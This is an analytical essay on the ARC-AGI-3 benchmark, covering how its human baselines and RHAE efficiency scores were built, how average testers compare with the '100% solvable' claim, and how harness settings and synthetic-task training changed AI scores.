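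Chen's system scores above every human average and below only the 100% panel figure. To match that figure, it would have to answer every test input correctly by itself, which no human tester had to do.

### Practice that the testers never had

In *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation attributes the speed of this rise to training on many similar tasks. It argues that developers can use this method to get around its safeguard against memorising answers, which was to keep the evaluation tasks hidden and make each one different. A model invents new puzzles in the ARC format, solves them and checks the solutions automatically. Developers then train it on the reasoning that worked and repeat the cycle, possibly for millions of tasks. The hidden tasks then closely resemble ones the model has practised, so it needs much less ability to adapt.

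The Foundation believes this has happened with leading models, "either incidentally or intentionally". As evidence, it quotes Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning during a test. The model correctly matched the digit 3 to green and 6 to magenta, although the prompt contained only digits and never mentioned ARC or its colours.

This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC data, but much weaker evidence that it was trained on millions of invented tasks, because the colour code appears in public ARC materials that any large collection of web text might include. The 2025 competition gives stronger support for the general idea. The winning team openly trained a small model on synthetic puzzles, which raised its score to 24%. The method clearly helps, but how much of the later scores it explains is unknown.

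If the Foundation is right, the human averages and the AI scores measure different things. The testers had a short tutorial and about 20 tasks in a session, while a model may have had more practice than a person could get in a lifetime. Practice might not help people nearly as much as it helps models. CogARC's online workers didn't become more accurate with practice, though their 75 tasks were very little compared with a model's training.

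## ARC-AGI-3: counting how many moves people need

The Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 so that training on imitations of the public tasks would help less. It replaced the grid puzzles with 135 small games, which it calls environments, and published only 25 of them. It built the other 110 around different mechanics from the public games and divided them into a semi-private and a private set of 55 each.

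When it switched to games, the Foundation also changed its measure to action efficiency, the number of moves a player needs to finish a level they haven't seen before.

### A game without instructions

Each environment is a game played on a 64×64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, players can use up to five keys, an undo button and clicks on individual cells. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. Each environment has at least six levels, and finishing one opens the next. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

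ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes one public environment, known only by the code tu93, as a maze with guards and, later, moving patrols. A new player has to work out which shape the keys control, what the guards do and what ends the level. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go".

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that human testers got the same list of available actions as AI models and the same prompt, which begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." ARC Prize told neither group that this was an ARC test.

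### Testing 486 people

The Foundation ran sessions several times a week at a testing centre in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate environments. The Foundation's blog post gives 458 participants without explaining the difference.

Participants earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each environment they finished. They had one attempt at each environment, although they could restart the level they were on. Staff asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30.

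The Foundation kept an environment only if at least two people independently finished every level. If an environment failed, its developer could watch replays to see where players got stuck and then revise it, so human testing helped to set the difficulty as well as measure it.

The Foundation excluded sessions in which people rushed through environments and abandoned the harder ones, and it ignored any play of 30 moves or fewer. As with ConceptARC, these filters probably raised the success rates.

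Many of the players who failed stopped early. The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, compared with 8.1 minutes for a successful one, and both are well short of the 20-minute limit. Some of those players might have succeeded if they had kept going.

### "100% solvable", but 42% solved

The Foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the environments. This is panel coverage again, and the two-solver rule guarantees it. The Foundation has also published results for the 25 public environments, which show how individual players did. A selection:

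| Environment | Players | Finished every level | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| cd82 | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| g50t | 14 | 3 | 21% |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |

Across all 25 environments, players finished every level in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. lp85 counts heavily in that figure because it had 54 players. If each environment counts equally, the average solve rate is 45%. In 15 environments, fewer than half of the players finished.

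The Foundation describes its panels as ten people per environment, but the table lists from 10 to 54. Larger groups are more likely to include two solvers.

Finishing every level is a strict standard, though. Only two of the 14 players finished all nine levels of bp35, but at least ten got through six. Over the whole public set, people achieved 1,614 of roughly 2,540 possible level completions, or about 63%. The difficulty doesn't always come at the end. In cd82, eight players finished and the other three never got past the third level, which the Foundation attributes to a steep start.

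These percentages may not apply to the hidden environments. The Foundation says in its paper that the private environments are significantly harder for both people and AI, but it says in its current testing policy that the public set is harder than the semi-private one. It has released human replays only for the public set, so outsiders can't check which environments are harder for people.

### How the score works

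The Foundation scores AI systems by Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"). For each level, it divides the human baseline *h* by the number of moves the AI took, *a*, and squares the result. It then averages the levels, with level 2 counting twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on:

```
level score       = (h / a)², but no more than 1.15
environment score = sum of (level number × level score)
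                    ÷ sum of all level numbers
```

If the baseline for a level is 10 moves, an AI scores 100% for that level if it takes 10 moves, 25% if it takes 20, and 1% if it takes 100. Unfinished levels score zero. The overall score is the average across environments.

Only moves count, so a model can think for any length of time between them. The Foundation squares the ratio to penalise systems that try moves blindly until something works. To limit costs, it stops a model that uses five times the baseline number of moves on a level, so a completed level earns at least 4%.

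The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* differs slightly from this, probably because of a typesetting error. It applies the 1.15 limit before squaring, which would allow a level score of about 132%. ARC Prize's official *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* limits the level score itself to 1.15, and the text of *ARC-AGI-3* also gives 115% as the maximum. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on an AI agent for these games, uses the same limit.

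A second cap limits the score for the whole environment to the weighted share of levels the player finished, however efficiently they played.

The environment ar25 shows how much this cap matters for people. It has eight levels, whose weights add up to 36. Its ten players completed 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 7, 6, 6, 5 and 0 levels:

- The five who finished could score at most 100% each.
- The player who completed seven levels could score at most 28/36, or 78%.
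- The two who completed six could score at most 21/36, or 58% each.
- The player who completed five could score at most 15/36, or 42%.
- The last player scored zero.

The average can't be higher than 73.6%, even if every player was as efficient as the baseline on every level they completed. Some were less efficient, so the real average is probably lower.

The same calculation for all 25 public environments gives a ceiling of about 64%, even after crediting players missing from the published top-ten lists with as many levels as they could have completed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. That is well below the ceiling and a much better estimate of ordinary human performance than 100%.

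### The median of those who finished

At launch, the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. The Foundation later changed it to the median player on each level, partly because an unlucky early choice in at least one level could make the lowest move count impossible to achieve, however well somebody played afterwards. It also raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%, so that a player who beat the baseline on most levels could make up for one weak level.

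The new baseline is less demanding, but it still doesn't represent the median tester, because it includes only people who completed the level. Ten people started ar25 and five finished its last level, so the baseline for that level is the third-fastest of the five. When the number of finishers is even, the Foundation takes the slower of the middle two. Fourteen people started bp35 and two finished its last level, so the baseline is the slower of those two, although the median starter didn't finish.

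The selection is strongest on the last levels, which also carry the most weight. When only two or three people finish a level, the median and the second-best are the same person, so the change made no difference to the final levels of five public environments.

The Foundation says the two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI. That is plausible for models that were scoring below 1%, but surprisingly small for people. If the median finisher used 50% more moves on a level than the second-best, their score for that level would rise from 44% to 100%.

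### From under 1% to 100%

When the Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, it contrasted a human score of 100% with AI scores below 1%. The LessWrong user momom2 called this "basically p-hacking", meaning the Foundation had chosen its measures to produce the result it wanted.

That goes too far, because the Foundation published its rules. But the comparison was misleading, because it compared panel coverage with an efficiency score on which the average tester would get about 48%. The Decoder, a technology news site, also warned its readers that people and machines were not on the same scale. Comparing 48% with less than 1% would still have shown an enormous gap.

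It closed within months. The Foundation's harness, the software that passes a model the game state and controls what it can remember between moves, turned out to matter a great deal. The Foundation now reports results for two harnesses:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
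| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch. The Claude Opus 5 result comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize's results page lists the near-perfect scores from October and November, and Faisal's account of the Foundation's December announcement gives the matching standard scores.

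Scores rose sharply in September with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Using the Provider Adapter at maximum reasoning effort, it needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer moves per level on average. The baseline leaves out everyone who failed a level, so it represents the typical successful player, who is harder to beat than the typical tester.

The Foundation found that the leading models play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game. It had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, with even a winning system needing far more exploration than a person.

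Astra's 99.9% run cost almost $19,000, or about $340 per environment, while the Foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each environment they tried, before bonuses.

Smaller systems have also improved quickly. Faisal reports that the AI company Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%. Frieder describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using an open model on a single graphics processor, without internet access. Its agents tested ideas about a game in short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files to consult later.

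### What equal conditions would mean

The Foundation says people and models received the same information. That is roughly true at the start of a game, but the information a player can use later depends on memory.

OpenAI looked into this in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, and found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part of that too. A 64×64 grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold at most 42 frames, though a game can last hundreds of moves.

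OpenAI reran the model with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public environments rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

The Foundation chose a bare harness because it wants to measure a model's general ability, without the human ingenuity that goes into software built for these particular games. In one of its tests, a harness from researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87, but left it at 0% on bp35. The Foundation concluded that a harness tuned on known games may not help with new ones. It also said, in a reply to OpenAI reported by The Decoder, that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons between models fair.

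This is a good argument against the Duke harness, but not against OpenAI's settings, which contain no strategies for the games. The Foundation has since accepted part of OpenAI's case by adding the Provider Adapter, which allows both features. But the Foundation still holds that a future AGI should succeed with the standard harness by deciding for itself what to write down.

The Astra results suggest that much of the standard harness's difficulty comes from the loss of memory. With the Provider Adapter, the model scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". With the standard harness, it scored 62.7% at maximum effort, 17.5% at low effort and 35.2% at "none". It may have done better at "none" than at low effort because, without private reasoning, it did more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness kept.

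The standard harness is useful for comparing models because it treats them all alike. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. The fair comparison was Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%.

The Provider Adapter compares models with people under more nearly equal conditions, because no tester had to forget their reasoning after every move. The match isn't exact, because the testers had no notepad and their memories were less reliable than stored text. They also saw coloured pictures, while the models read grids as text, and they had a time limit, while the models had a move limit.

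The choice of harness matters less in a comparison with the average tester. Astra's 62.7% is already above OpenAI's human estimate of 48%, though that estimate covers the public environments and Astra's score covers the semi-private ones.

### The next version

The Foundation calls the gap between AI and human-level general intelligence "definitionally a moving target" that requires new benchmarks as AI improves. Its president, Greg Kamradt, said in OpenAI's launch announcement that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". But the Foundation declined to call the model AGI, noting that the games are small, with predictable rules and fixed goals, unlike most of the real world.

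This fits the Foundation's definition of AGI, but it is an odd way to use a benchmark, because a low AI score counts as evidence that AGI has not arrived, while a perfect score is mainly a reason for the Foundation to build another test.

Faisal reports that the Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It will focus on what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. After the Astra result, the Foundation also said it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. Invention is much less obviously easy for untrained people than learning a small game, so the Foundation will have more to prove when it tests people on ARC-AGI-4.
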